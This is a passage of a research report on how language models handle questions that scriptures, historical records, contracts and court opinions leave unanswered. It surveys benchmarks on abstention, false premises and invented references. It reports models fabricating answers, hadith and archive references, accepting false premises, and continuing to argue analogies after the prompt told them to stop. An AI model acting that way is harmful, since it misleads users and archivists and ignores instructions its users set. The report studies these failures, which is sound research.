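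A sound reply therefore separates what the text contains from what a tradition infers from it. Asked "Does the New Testament allow organs in church?", a model could reply that the New Testament doesn't mention organs in worship, that some Reformed churches conclude they are forbidden, and that Anglicans and Lutherans conclude they are allowed. A bare "yes" or "no" would present one tradition's inference as the content of the text.

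### Questions with no answer in the Qur'an

The most direct test of scriptural silence is a competition described in *Qur'an QA 2023 Shared Task* (Malhas, Mansour and Elsayed, 2023). The organisers set two tasks and included questions that the Qur'an doesn't answer, to make the tasks more realistic, according to the competition's website (Qur'an QA 2023).

In the first task, a system received a question in modern Arabic and had to find the passages that answer it, out of 1,266 that together cover the whole Qur'an. It could return up to ten passages or none. Of the 251 questions, 37 had no answer. Teams could use 30 of these to build their systems, which left seven for the final test.

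Most of the questions came from an earlier collection, AyaTEC, which covers what curious and sceptical people might ask. Malhas and colleagues added 52 for the final test. For each new question, two people who knew the Qur'an well looked for verses that might answer it, and three Qur'an specialists judged the verses they found. Finding no answer this way is much stronger evidence that the Qur'an doesn't contain one than a failed keyword search.

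In the second task, the system received a single passage with each question and had to copy out every answer in it. Of 1,562 question–passage pairs, 76 had no answer. The organisers made these by taking questions that the Qur'an never answers and pairing them with passages from a keyword search, so that question and passage would share some words. They deliberately avoided pairing answerable questions with the wrong passages.

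Because of that decision, a system can learn which questions never have an answer and ignore the passage. ElKomy and Sarhan found that 90% of the no-answer pairs they examined belonged to a group with repeated questions or passages, where a system can succeed by memorising. A good score on these pairs is therefore weak evidence that a system checked the passage.

### All-or-nothing scoring

For an answerable question in the first task, the score depends on how high the right passages appear in the system's list:

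score = (sum of the precision at each right passage) / (number of right passages)

Precision at a given place in the list is the share of passages up to that point that answer the question. If two passages answer a question and a system lists them first and third, the precision is 1/1 at first place and 2/3 at third. The score is the average of the two, (1 + 0.67)/2, or about 0.83.

On a question with no answer, a system scores 1 if it returns nothing and 0 if it returns any passage, even with low confidence.

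Under this rule, a system that returned nothing for every question would have got seven of the 52 test questions right and scored about 0.135. Only four of the 22 entries did better. The winning entry scored 0.25, and the organisers' keyword-search baseline scored 0.09. The scores were low mainly because finding every relevant passage is hard, but they also make the ranking a poor guide to which systems could recognise when the source had no answer.

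### Thresholds and scores

According to Malhas and colleagues, most systems did not explicitly try to handle questions with no answer. ElKomy and Sarhan, whose team won both tasks, used a system that added up the scores of the best-matching passages for each question and returned nothing if the total fell below a threshold. They set the threshold so that 15% of the questions would fall below it, since about 15% of the development questions had no answer.

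This quota makes the system report silence about 15% of the time, whether the true share is zero or half. Knowing the average doesn't help a person who asks a single question. Malhas and colleagues commented that the team should have tuned the threshold instead.

The following scores are for three of the team's models on the 25 development questions, averaged over several runs:

| Model | All questions | No answer | One right passage | Several right passages |
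|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 35% | 43% | 46% | 28% |
| CAMeLBERT | 29% | 18% | 51% | 24% |
| AraELECTRA | 27% | 19% | 38% | 24% |

A system that returned nothing for a random 15% of the questions would be right on 15% of the no-answer questions on average. Two of the three models barely beat that. AraBERT did much better, but the development set has only four no-answer questions, so each one is worth 25 points. ElKomy and Sarhan warn that their thresholds were very sensitive to the choice of model and that development scores may not reflect real performance.

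The second task's no-answer pairs were also hard. ElKomy and Sarhan's models scored between 10% and 35% on the ten such pairs in the development set, and the model with the best overall score, 53%, scored only 18% on them. These pairs are so rare that a system can do badly on all of them and still rank first.

There is less information about the final test. Malhas and colleagues report that one team recognised more than half of the seven no-answer questions, so at least four. Those four would account for over a third of that team's score of 0.20. In *GYM at Qur’an QA 2023 Shared Task*, another team, Mahmoudi, Morshedzadeh and Eetemadi (2023), blamed some of their poor results on a threshold they hadn't adjusted for such questions.

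### From small Arabic models to chatbots

Most entries used small BERT-family models, which can rank or extract text but don't converse. The team that recognised more than half of the no-answer questions instead translated the questions into English and used two OpenAI models, and the runner-up in the second task used GPT-4.

The Al-Jawaab team, which used GPT-4, instructed the model to reply "No Answer" if the passage didn't contain an answer. GPT-4 often gave answers that weren't in the passage, so the team's program deleted them and submitted "no answer" if nothing was left. GPT-4 could therefore invent an answer to an unanswerable question and still earn full marks. Deleting these answers made the system as a whole safer, but its score can't show whether GPT-4 had recognised that the passage contained no answer.

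In a follow-up, *Optimized Quran Passage Retrieval Using an Expanded QA Dataset*, Basem, Oshallah and colleagues (2024) increased the 251 questions to 629, and then to 1,895 by rewording them. After training on the larger set, one BERT model recognised 75% of no-answer questions, up from 25%. These percentages match scores of three and one out of four, so they may come from the same four development questions. Basem and colleagues report that another model, AraBERT-large, also became better at recognising such questions, mainly because of the larger question set.

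Nobody appears to have published results for the leading models of 2026 on the 37 original questions. Very few studies test how models answer when a scripture is truly silent. The newer benchmarks on Islam are larger and test more capable models, but they mostly measure something else.

### Caution about rulings that exist

FiqhQA, a question set by Atif and colleagues, covers Islamic rulings on matters such as prayer, fasting and marriage. It has 120 questions, each written in Arabic and English and answered separately for each of the four main Sunni schools, which makes 960 items. The answers come from an encyclopedia of Islamic law, so every question has one. A model's abstention therefore can't be correct on the grounds that the sources are silent, though it may accurately reflect a gap in the model's knowledge.

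Atif and colleagues ran the abstention test on a tenth of the items, 48 in each language. The prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it had the slightest doubt, and threatened it with jail. A stricter version added that the user would go to prison too.

The models responded very differently in Arabic and English. With the first prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash abstained on 90% of the Arabic questions and 20% of the English ones. With the stricter prompt, Fanar, a model built for both languages, abstained on 84% of the Arabic questions but only 4% of the English ones, and 54% of its English replies were wrong. The stricter prompt made Fanar less cautious in English, where it had abstained on 25% of questions with the first prompt.

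Whether a school has a ruling doesn't depend on the language of the question, so these differences in abstention can't reflect the sources. The models were less accurate in Arabic, which may explain part of the gap. GPT-4o, the most accurate model, gave fully correct answers to 46% of the English questions and 28% of the Arabic ones when it had no instruction to abstain. But this difference in accuracy is much smaller than the difference in abstention.

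Gemini was so cautious in Arabic that it gave a wrong answer only about 1% of the time, which Atif and colleagues describe as conservative and reliable. But without the warning, 77% of its Arabic answers to the full set had been at least partly right, so it must have withheld many useful answers to avoid the wrong ones. GPT-4o, by contrast, never abstained in English with the first prompt, and it was wrong on about 45% of the questions.

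Atif and colleagues quote a proverb among Muslim jurists that whoever says "I don't know" has gathered half of knowledge. FiqhQA tests whether models say "I don't know", and counts a reply as an abstention only if they do. A jurist could also honestly reply that the school has no ruling on the matter, but FiqhQA does not count that as an abstention.

### False premises about books of law

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 38 works of Islamic law from seven schools. The models had no access to the books. Fifty-one of the questions contain a deliberate mistake. Fifteen assign a book to the wrong school, fifteen to the wrong author and fifteen to the wrong period, and six change a legal condition. One asks how a "major Maliki work" exemplifies Maliki methods, although the book is Hanafi. Another wrongly states that the law requires four men to witness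 a marriage, then asks what happens if only three witnesses attend.

This is how often each model accepted the mistake, with and without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 51% | 61% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45% | 41% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 18% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 25% |
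| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 8% |

(According to the paper's abstract, six of the nine models accepted more than 40% of the false premises. The detailed results show four without examples and five with them.)

The best models of 2025 were already good at rejecting false premises. Models that accepted more of them also did worse on the benchmark as a whole, which suggests that much of the problem was ignorance. A model that doesn't know which school a book belongs to has little basis for contradicting the user. Worked examples made models slightly worse at rejecting false premises on average, perhaps because the examples show a question followed by a direct answer.

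The correct facts are in print, so these questions don't involve silence either, but it is still relevant that the models rarely abstained. GPT-5 gave fully correct answers to 68% of the ordinary questions with examples and abstained on about 0.1%. No model abstained on more than 4% overall. Elmahjub and colleagues found many fabrications in tasks that require an exact list, such as the conditions for a valid contract. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave two conditions for an advance-payment sale that aren't in the reference answer. A model can avoid this error only if it has learned which items are on the list and that there are no others.

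One of the tasks is almost a test of whether models recognise silence. It asks whether a named book discusses a certain concept, and requires a page number if the answer is "yes". There are 267 such questions, more than a third of the benchmark. However, Elmahjub and colleagues derived them from entries that their expert had extracted from the books, so the right answer may nearly always be "yes", in which case a model that simply agrees would do very well. The scores also suggest this. When given examples, Llama 3.1 8B got 98% of these questions right, more than any other model, although it was the weakest on the benchmark overall. If half of the questions named concepts that the book never discusses, the task would test whether a model can recognise when a particular book is silent.

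### Verses beyond the end of a chapter

*IslamicMMLU*, a multiple-choice test by Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026), rewards models for recognizing that a verse doesn't exist. In 1,066 of its questions, the model gets a chapter and verse number and has to pick the text of that verse. One of the four options is always "No verse at this position". It is correct only for trap questions, in which the number is higher than the chapter's last verse. For example, a question about the seventh verse of chapter 112 would be a trap, because that chapter has four verses.

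The breakdown by question type doesn't separate the traps from the ordinary questions. Gemini 3 Flash got 99.1% of all the verse questions right, so it can have missed about ten traps at most. For weaker models, the combined figure is little help. DeepSeek V3.2 picked the right number of verses in a chapter 99% of the time, and that number is all a model needs to spot a trap, but it got only 42% of the verse questions right. It may have spotted the traps and failed on the wording of real verses, or it may have failed to apply the chapter's length to the traps.

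Even a perfect score on the traps would be limited evidence that a model can recognize when scripture is silent. Counting verses is enough to show that a verse number doesn't exist, but showing that no verse answers a question requires understanding all of them. The test also lists the right reply as an option, so the model doesn't have to produce it unprompted.

Hadith, the reports of Muhammad's words and deeds, are a harder case than the Qur'an because they don't form a single closed book. Abdelaal and colleagues use the six collections that Sunni Muslims regard as most reliable, but Shia Muslims use others. A reply that "no hadith mentions this" therefore needs to specify the collections, just as a claim about "the Bible" depends on which canon is meant. Models also invent hadith, and 13 teams entered a separate competition, IslamicEval 2025, on models' hallucinations about the Qur'an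 and hadith.

*IslamicMMLU* includes some invented hadith, but they come from Arabic poems. Recognising that a poem is not a hadith is probably easier than recognising that a plausible saying appears in none of the collections.

Another part of the test relates to whether models distinguish the text from a tradition's inferences. It has 800 questions about rulings that don't mention a school, and each of the four options is correct for a different Sunni school. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 36% of the time, compared with 25% for an even split, while Gemini 3 Flash chose almost evenly. An even split isn't ideal, though, because a Maliki who asks about a prayer needs the Maliki ruling, or all four rulings labeled by school, and a model that has to answer with a single letter can give neither.

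## Tests and reports on historical records

Nobody can check the history of a village as completely as specialists can check the Qur'an, because people wrote down only a small part of what happened and much of that writing has been lost. Historians therefore have to judge whether a gap in the surviving records is evidence against an event or only means that the records are poor.

### The argument from silence

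An argument from silence infers that an event didn't happen because a source doesn't mention it. The French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos set out the conditions for such arguments in their manual *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898). The first obstacle is that a lost document may have mentioned the event. Where the documents survive, Langlois and Seignobos accept the argument in two cases. In the first, the author set out to record every fact of a certain kind and knew them all. Tacitus meant to list the peoples of Germany, so the two historians take a people's absence from his list as proof that it didn't exist at the time. In the second, the fact was so central to the subject that the author couldn't have left it out. They argue that Gregory of Tours could not have described the lives of the Frankish kings without mentioning regular assemblies of the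 Frankish people, if there had been any.

The Tacitus example follows the coverage rule that CROWN-QA tests. The Gregory example depends on a guess about what an author would have found worth mentioning, and such guesses can be wrong. For example, Pliny the Younger saw Vesuvius erupt in AD 79 and described it in two letters. Neither mentions the destruction of Pompeii or Herculaneum, though the eruption buried both towns.

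The philosopher Timothy McGrew analysed the argument in terms of probability in *The Argument from Silence* (2014). Its strength depends on how likely the silence would be if the event had happened, compared with how likely it would be otherwise. Let p be the probability of the event before anyone checks the source, and m the probability that a mention would exist today if the event had happened. If the source wouldn't have invented the event, the probability after finding no mention is

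p(1 − m) / (1 − pm)

This is the formula for a failed search, with m in place of r. The classic conditions are that the author would have known of the event and recorded it, and that the record survives. They become three factors:

m = P(author knew) × P(author recorded it, if known) × P(record survives, if written)

### The same silence in two records

Suppose a historian thinks there is a 50% chance that a village mill burned down in 1743. Neither the account book of the estate that owned the mill nor the letters of a merchant in a distant town mention a fire. With invented but plausible figures, the two silences have very different weights:

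| | Estate's account book | Merchant's letters |
|---|---|---|
| Writer knew of the fire | 99% | 50% |
| Writer recorded it, if he knew | 98% | 10% |
| Page survives, if he wrote it | 98% | 30% |
| Chance of a surviving mention (m) | 95% | 1.5% |
| Chance of a fire, given the silence | 5% | 49.6% |

The account book makes the fire very unlikely, but the letters barely change its probability. Even ten merchants with equally patchy letters would lower the chance of a fire only to 46%, assuming their silences are independent.

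One weak factor is enough to make a good source's silence much weaker evidence. If a third of the account book's pages for 1743 are missing and nobody knows what they covered, its silence leaves a 26% chance of a fire. Other evidence also affects the result. If archaeologists have found charred beams at the site and the historian therefore starts with a 95% chance of a fire, the complete account book's silence lowers it only to 48%.

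Historians can rarely measure m, so the formula mostly helps to show which assumption an argument depends on. It also allows an answer between CROWN-QA's "no" and "unknown". At 5%, a historian would say the fire probably didn't happen. To give this answer, a language model would have to consider what an estate's steward normally wrote down.

### Inferred absence in the Seshat databank

Seshat is a databank in which historians and research assistants record the traits of past societies, mostly from about 4000 BCE to 1850 CE. In *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues turned about 36,000 of its entries into multiple-choice questions. Each question asks whether a trait was present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent in a given society and period. "Inferred" means that direct evidence is lacking or sparse, but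 indirect evidence suggests that the trait was present or absent.

Some of these entries are based on arguments from silence. Seshat codes the spear-thrower as inferred absent in Yemen between 1200 and 801 BCE because it doesn't seem to appear in rock art that shows warriors. This inference is reasonable if the artists usually drew a warrior's weapons.

But the codes don't consistently separate silence from direct evidence. A risk of death in Akkadian rituals is coded "absent" because a "detailed" source doesn't mention it. Two entries for the early West African town of Jenne-jeno give the same remark, that archaeologists have found no evidence of social ranking. It supports "absent" for local administrators in one period and "inferred absent" for debt relief in the next. A model could therefore reason well about the evidence and still choose the wrong code.

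Hauser and colleagues tested seven models in August 2024. They used balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each of the four codes, because a model that always chose "present" would get 47% of the questions right. Its balanced accuracy would be only 25%. The scores ranged from 33.6% for Llama-3.1-8B to 46.0% for GPT-4-Turbo. With only "present" and "absent", they ranged from 57.6% to 63.2%, where guessing gives 50%. The models therefore struggled to say whether a trait existed at all, as well as to separate evidence from inference.

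The paper shows how often each model chose each code, and GPT-4o favoured the inferred ones, but it doesn't give separate accuracy figures for the inferred codes. Anyone could work them out, because the models' individual responses are public, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*. That page lists scores of 0.53 for both Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4-Turbo. If these are simple proportions of correct answers, the two models did only slightly better than they would have by always choosing "present".

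The prompt may have lowered the models' scores. As printed, its general instructions use the letter B for "absent", while the questions use B for "inferred present". The prompt's worked examples follow the questions' order, but a model that relied on the instructions would have given the wrong letter even when its underlying answer was correct.

Models did better on earlier periods. GPT-4-Turbo scored 55% on 8000–6000 BCE and 39% on the period after 1500 CE, possibly because general knowledge rules out many traits in very early societies. For example, Seshat codes written fiction as absent in one society of 7800–7200 BCE, with a note that the "urban revolution" came only after 3800 BCE. A model can get this right without information about that society's surviving records.

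HiST-LLM can't show whether models recognise when the records are silent. Seshat, the database behind the test, marks which facts are unknown, but the test has no "unknown" option, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to such entries. The prompt also tells models to answer even if they are unsure.

### Newer history tests

The models tested in HiST-LLM are now very old, and newer ones do very well on some history exams. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Polish school-leaving history exam from three years. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 97% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96%, while the average examinee scored 44%.

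On a question about the order in which some historical sources appeared, six of the eight models consistently relied on what the sources described and neglected who had written them and in what circumstances. This remaining weakness matters for arguments from silence, which require attention to the author because the same omission means different things in a steward's accounts and a merchant's letters.

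Models did less well in other comparisons. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) compared models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students on questions about the Chinese imperial examinations. The best models were competitive at historical reasoning, but on factual questions and the interpretation of terms they were far behind historians who had access to reference works. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026) compared five history benchmarks and found that performance fell sharply when the questions moved from multiple choice to open-ended answers, or from Western to global history. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) noted that nobody had systematically evaluated dedicated reasoning models on historical tasks.

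None of these results measures whether a model can tell when the records don't settle a question. A high exam score is weak evidence of that ability, because an exam question normally has an answer.

### Identifying people in Mongol-era sources

In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) asked five models whether two names from sources on the Mongol world belong to the same person. This can be hard to tell, because one ruler's names may look nothing alike in different scripts and languages, while two different people both appear as Oghul Qaimish. The models could answer "same", "different" or "ambiguous", and Chen and Zhang counted "ambiguous" as an abstention.

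In one condition the models saw only the names and their languages or scripts. In another they also saw a short description drawn from the sources, with details such as dates, relatives and offices:

| Model | Abstained, names only | Right when it answered, names only | Right with source evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 100% | 99% |
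| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 67% | 88% |

(The figures for names alone cover 316 pairs. Source evidence was available for 108 of them.)

The four commercial models mostly abstained when they had only names and answered correctly when they had good evidence. This strongly suggests that they can respond to how much information they have. But Chen and Zhang could find traceable evidence on both people in each of the 108 pairs, and surviving records are often much thinner.

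Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because it counts every abstention as wrong. Given only names, Sol had an accuracy of 4% and Qwen 67%, although Sol never gave a wrong answer and Qwen gave more than a hundred. In five of the pairs, two different people have exactly the same name, and all five models scored zero on these without further evidence. Abstaining is a sensible reply to two identical names, so only the replies of "same" were real mistakes.

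Names could also cause errors when a model had enough evidence. Qwen got 94% of the pairs right from the descriptions alone, but 88% when it also saw the names. All 13 of its errors with the names merged two people into one, and it had kept ten of those pairs apart when it saw only the descriptions.

Chen and Zhang then gave the models descriptions of the wrong people and told them that the descriptions were wrong. The three GPT models still abstained on 78% to 96% of the pairs. Gemini abstained on only 3% to 6%, compared with 80% when given the same names without descriptions, and its accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance. Joren and colleagues suspected that models also become more likely to answer when given documents that don't contain the answer.

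Ten further pairs came closest to cases where the sources are silent, because scholars have not settled whether the names belong to the same person. All five models abstained on all ten, but the prompt described the cases as unresolved and made choosing optional. Qwen had never abstained on the 316 ordinary pairs, so the instruction probably explains the result. A better test would mix unresolved pairs with resolved ones and give no hint.

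### Inventing what the archive left out

Some records are silent about certain lives because the people in power had no interest in recording them. The archives of Atlantic slavery contain little about what enslaved people thought or did, except where it concerned their owners. In the formula above, m is close to zero for most events in an enslaved woman's life, so the absence of a record is almost no evidence that an event didn't happen.

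The literary scholar Saidiya Hartman responded to gaps in the archive with "critical fabulation", a term from her essay *Venus in Two Acts* (2008). It means telling openly speculative stories about what might have happened, based on the surviving fragments. In *Critical Confabulation* (2025), Sui, Duede and colleagues propose that language models could help. They argue that historians who accept only well-documented accounts repeat the exclusions of the people who made the archive. Reconstructing lives from fragments takes a lot of close reading, and a model could quickly suggest several possibilities for a scholar to examine.

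Sui and colleagues tested models on a collection of Black writing from the early 1700s to the present. They removed documents that overlapped heavily with the training data of OLMo-2, a fully open model, and picked 156 little-known people who hardly appear in that data. OpenAI's o3 compiled a timeline for each person from the remaining documents. The researchers then hid one event at a time and asked models to describe it in one sentence, given its date and the rest of the timeline.

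A program counted a sentence as correct if its storyline was similar enough to that of the hidden event. GPT-5-chat did best, with 51% correct under the basic prompt and 60% when the prompt named the type of event and asked the model to act as a storytelling historian. Most other models stayed below 50%. On average, models were right about 45% of the time on jobs and other roles. They did worst on beliefs and opinions, which official records are especially likely to leave out, and were right only 25% of the time.

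Even the sentences counted as correct may contain false details, because the similarity cutoff was based on the judgments of one history student, who was told to accept small differences as long as the gist matched. The student also noticed that the model often misdated events or repeated them. All the hidden events were recorded in some document. Events that nobody recorded may be less predictable, and guesses about them can't be checked against a record.

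The strongest argument for critical confabulation is that the invention stays within the evidence and readers know it is invention. The experiment didn't test whether readers would know. Its prompts asked for a single sentence with no commentary, and one included the instruction to "commit confidently to bold, creative inference". The resulting sentences look just like entries in a factual timeline. If someone copied one into a family tree or a museum database, later readers couldn't tell it was a guess, and a search tool might return it to another model as a source. Sui and colleagues leave ethical safeguards and tracking where each claim comes from to future work.

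Invented details can be useful if readers know where they came from. Readers can treat "Emzara" as a later addition to the story of Noah because they know the name comes from Jubilees. A model's reconstruction would need a similar label, the documents it was based on, and some of the alternatives. A historian could then use it to decide where to look next. The best model describes a different event at least 40% of the time, so its sentences are not reliable enough to enter the record as facts.

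### Invented references in archives

Archivists already deal with unlabelled inventions. In December 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose archives are an important source on wars and humanitarian aid, warned in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent references, including catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and whole platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* names two of the inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

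The notice goes further and states that such tools always produce an answer and "cannot indicate that no information exists". Taken literally, this is false, since Sol abstained on 96% of the name pairs. Models also often abstained in AbstentionBench, and in *RefusalBench* they usually reported missing information when a single document lacked the answer. The ICRC reasons that these tools exist to generate content, but a model can also generate the sentence "I know of no such document".

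The tests explicitly allowed models to abstain. A student who asks a chatbot for a file number usually doesn't offer that option, so models may abstain less often in ordinary use. A chatbot that answers from memory also has no good basis for saying that the ICRC holds no file on a subject. Even with access to the online catalogue, it could report only that the catalogue doesn't list one.

Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that ChatGPT generates an estimated 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email. Some of these questions cite publications or unique historical documents that don't exist. The 15% includes any ChatGPT questions whose references are genuine, so it isn't a rate of fabrication.

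Such reports are good evidence that invented references reach archives and waste their staff's time. They can't show how often chatbots invent references, because nobody knows how many replies the chatbots gave in total. If an archive receives 100 invented references, the fabrication rate would be 50% if chatbots gave 200 replies, but 0.05% if they gave 200,000. The archive never hears from people whose chatbot admitted that it didn't know, or from those who believed a false reference and didn't try to find the document. The reports also can't show whether newer models invent references less often without totals for each model and period.

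Falls said that it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist than to check a publication. A librarian can look up the issue in which a journal article should appear, but a letter might be in an uncatalogued box or at another institution. Suppose an archivist thinks there is a 50% chance that a requested letter is real, and the catalogue lists 60% of the archive's letters. If the letter isn't in the catalogue, there is still a 29% chance it exists, so the archivist may have to search the boxes by hand. The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to check their sources first and to disclose which ones came from AI, and it will probably limit the time its staff spend on verification.

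## Tests and reports on statutes, contracts and case law

A court usually has to decide the case in front of it, even if the law doesn't address the question. Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code, which dates from 1804, judges can be prosecuted if they refuse to decide because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. Under the Swiss Civil Code, a court that finds no answer in statute or custom applies the rule that it would make as a legislator. A language model that replies only that the law is silent can therefore be correct but leave out how a court would deal with the gap, which the user needs to know.

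### What courts do when the text is silent

Many gaps have a default rule, which applies unless the people involved have arranged something else. For example, if someone dies without a will, the law of intestacy determines who inherits.

Courts may also reason by analogy. In 1896, New York's highest court ruled on a theft of money from a steamboat passenger's cabin. Innkeepers were liable for such thefts even if they hadn't been careless, but railways were liable for thefts from sleeping cars only if they had been careless. The court decided that the cabin was more like a room at an inn, so the steamboat company had to pay.

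Another approach is to infer that a list excludes whatever it doesn't mention. If a lease allows "one cat or one dog", the tenant probably may not keep a rabbit. This inference assumes the list is complete, so it fails if the list only gives examples. Courts generally treat the list of crimes as complete, because they may not punish an act that no law made a crime.

Analogy and exclusion can lead to opposite results. A rabbit is no more trouble than a dog, so the tenant could argue that the permission extends to rabbits. The lease alone doesn't settle which argument wins, just as the New Testament doesn't settle whether its silence forbids organs in church.

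### A contract without a delivery date

Suppose a bakery in Ohio orders two tonnes of flour from a local mill. The contract states the quantity and the price but no delivery date, and the bakery asks a model when the flour is due. A full reply has two parts:

- The contract doesn't give a delivery date.
- Section 2-309 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which Ohio has adopted for sales of goods, therefore requires delivery within a reasonable time.

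Either part can be wrong on its own. To support the first, the model has to check the whole contract, including any incorporated standard terms. To support the second, it has to check which law governs the contract and whether the parties' past dealings settle the matter. If the mill has for years delivered within a week, a court may treat that practice as evidence of what the parties meant.

The answer "The contract requires delivery within a reasonable time" is right about when the mill must deliver but wrong about the contract, which gives no delivery time. Answering "The contract doesn't say, so the mill can deliver whenever it likes" correctly reports that omission but misstates the law, which requires delivery within a reasonable time.

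Graders can easily penalise the second part. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, a 2026 paper on training legal models, instructs a grader to use only the legal text supplied with the question. If that text were just the flour contract, the grader would mark the sentence about a reasonable time as unsupported, although it is the part the bakery needs. To grade the answer fairly, the grader would also need to see the code.

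### Whether a contract mentions something

ContractNLI (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) tests whether a model can tell that a contract doesn't address a matter. The model reads a non-disclosure agreement and, for each of 17 fixed statements, such as that the recipient may copy confidential information, decides whether the agreement supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention the matter. The official test set has 123 agreements and 2,091 judgments, of which 903 (43%) are "not mentioned". These are real gaps in documents that a person can read in full, so they are closer to the silence this report covers than most test questions are.

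Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models on it in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right most often, at 83%, and Qwen-3.5-4B least often, at 74%. GPT-6 Astra scored 82% at about eleven times Gemini's cost. Always answering "supported" would score 46%.

Accuracy on silence in particular varied more. The researchers took one statement from each of 93 agreements and put it to four models twelve times. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 85% of the time when the agreement didn't mention the matter, but only 66% of the time when it contradicted the statement. Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, had the opposite profile, with 60% and 92%. (Only 13 of the statements were contradictions, so those figures are rough.)

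On 13 of the 42 statements about unmentioned matters, Jev gave the same wrong answer all twelve times, so asking again couldn't correct these errors. It answered "contradicted" for eight of the statements and "supported" for five. The more common mistake, reading silence as a denial, resembles over-closure. Taking a majority vote of three answers changed the four models' accuracy by at most about one percentage point, and sometimes lowered it.

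### Claims that a court opinion doesn't contain

Lawyers often follow a citation with a short description of the case in brackets, such as "(holding that the threat was a crime)". Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, used a language model to write 3,396 such descriptions for decisions of New York's highest court. Seven models read each full opinion and judged whether it supported the description, refuted it or didn't contain the claim. Some of the claims missing from the opinions involved a precedent that the opinion never cites or a plausible detail such as the length of a defendant's sentence. Others stated that the court had declined to address an argument that the opinion never discusses.

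The models accepted 15% of the missing claims as supported, but only 4% of the refuted ones. Much of the difference came from Llama 3.3 70B, which accepted 49% of the missing claims. Without it, the averages are about 10% and 4%, so absence was still harder to detect than contradiction. Gemini 3 Flash accepted fewer than 4% of either kind, but it may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to build the test.

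Some of the errors are debatable. One opinion upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of the state's traffic law, and the description called the offence "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". Many models accepted this. Demir and Canbaz count that as a mistake because those words appear nowhere in the opinion, and they suggest that the models relied on what they already knew about the law. But the description is accurate, as the statute shows. Whether the claim is missing from the source depends on whether the source includes the statute that the opinion cites.

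Models can also draw an analogy when the cases give no basis for one. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) summarized trade-secret cases as lists of relevant facts, such as "security measures" or "disclosure in a public forum". A model had to argue for each side by citing an earlier case with facts in common. In 30 sets of cases, the current case shared no listed fact with either earlier case, and the researchers instructed the model in the prompt to say so and stop.

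Most of the eight models argued anyway. Three argued in every set, GPT-4o stopped in 87% of the sets, and the other four fell in between. The tests date from May 2025, so newer models may do better.

The arguments mostly used facts that were in the cases, so a check for invented facts would have missed the problem. In one example, a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek R1 wrote that it should stop if the cases had nothing in common, then falsely claimed that two facts appeared in both. A human lawyer might have looked for a looser resemblance that the lists left out, but the instructions did not allow this.

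### Choosing a holding when none is right

Demir's test with missing holdings used CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 passages with five candidate holdings each. For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one, which made "None of these" the right answer. Demir left the correct holding in place for the other 3,644.

The models were six ordinary language models and four decision models, the type to which Jev belongs. A wrong pick means choosing a holding when none was right, and a needless abstention means choosing "none" when the right holding was there:

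| Model | Type | Right on the original test | Wrong picks | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 78% | 30% | 26% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 85% | 41% | 10% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 88% | 57% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72% | 61% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Text | 88% | 38% | 4% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Text | 75% | 62% | 7% |
| Mistral Small | Text | 71% | 65% | 8% |
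| GPT-6 Luna | Text | 78% | 67% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Text | 75% | 81% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Text | 67% | 86% | 2% |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks but abstained on about a quarter of the items that had a correct holding. Gemini picked wrongly somewhat more often but abstained on far fewer of those items, so it was probably better at telling which items had a correct holding.

A decision model is built on a language model, but it returns a probability for each option instead of text. The company TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026 and trains it so that these probabilities match how often its answers are right. RLCR, the training method that rewards accurate confidence, is meant to do the same.

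Users can use the probabilities to set how cautious the system is. Suppose a model gives its top-ranked holding a 40% chance and "none" 35%. By default, it picks the holding, but a law firm could have it abstain whenever "none" exceeds 30%. This would prevent some wrong citations but also send more correct ones to a person for checking.

How well such a cutoff works depends on how well the probabilities separate items with a right holding from items without one. The AUROC for the probability of "none" was 0.89 for pplx-decider and 0.78 for Jev. Jev's rate of wrong picks was therefore low because it abstained more readily, not because it was better at detecting when the right holding was missing. With its cutoff set to give the same rate of needless abstentions as Gemini, pplx-decider detected 58% of the items without a right holding, compared with Gemini's 62%.

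Ordinary models can also give a confidence level, but it may not help much. In a pilot, the confidence GPT-6 Luna gave for its wrong picks averaged 91%.

### Combining two models, and copying one

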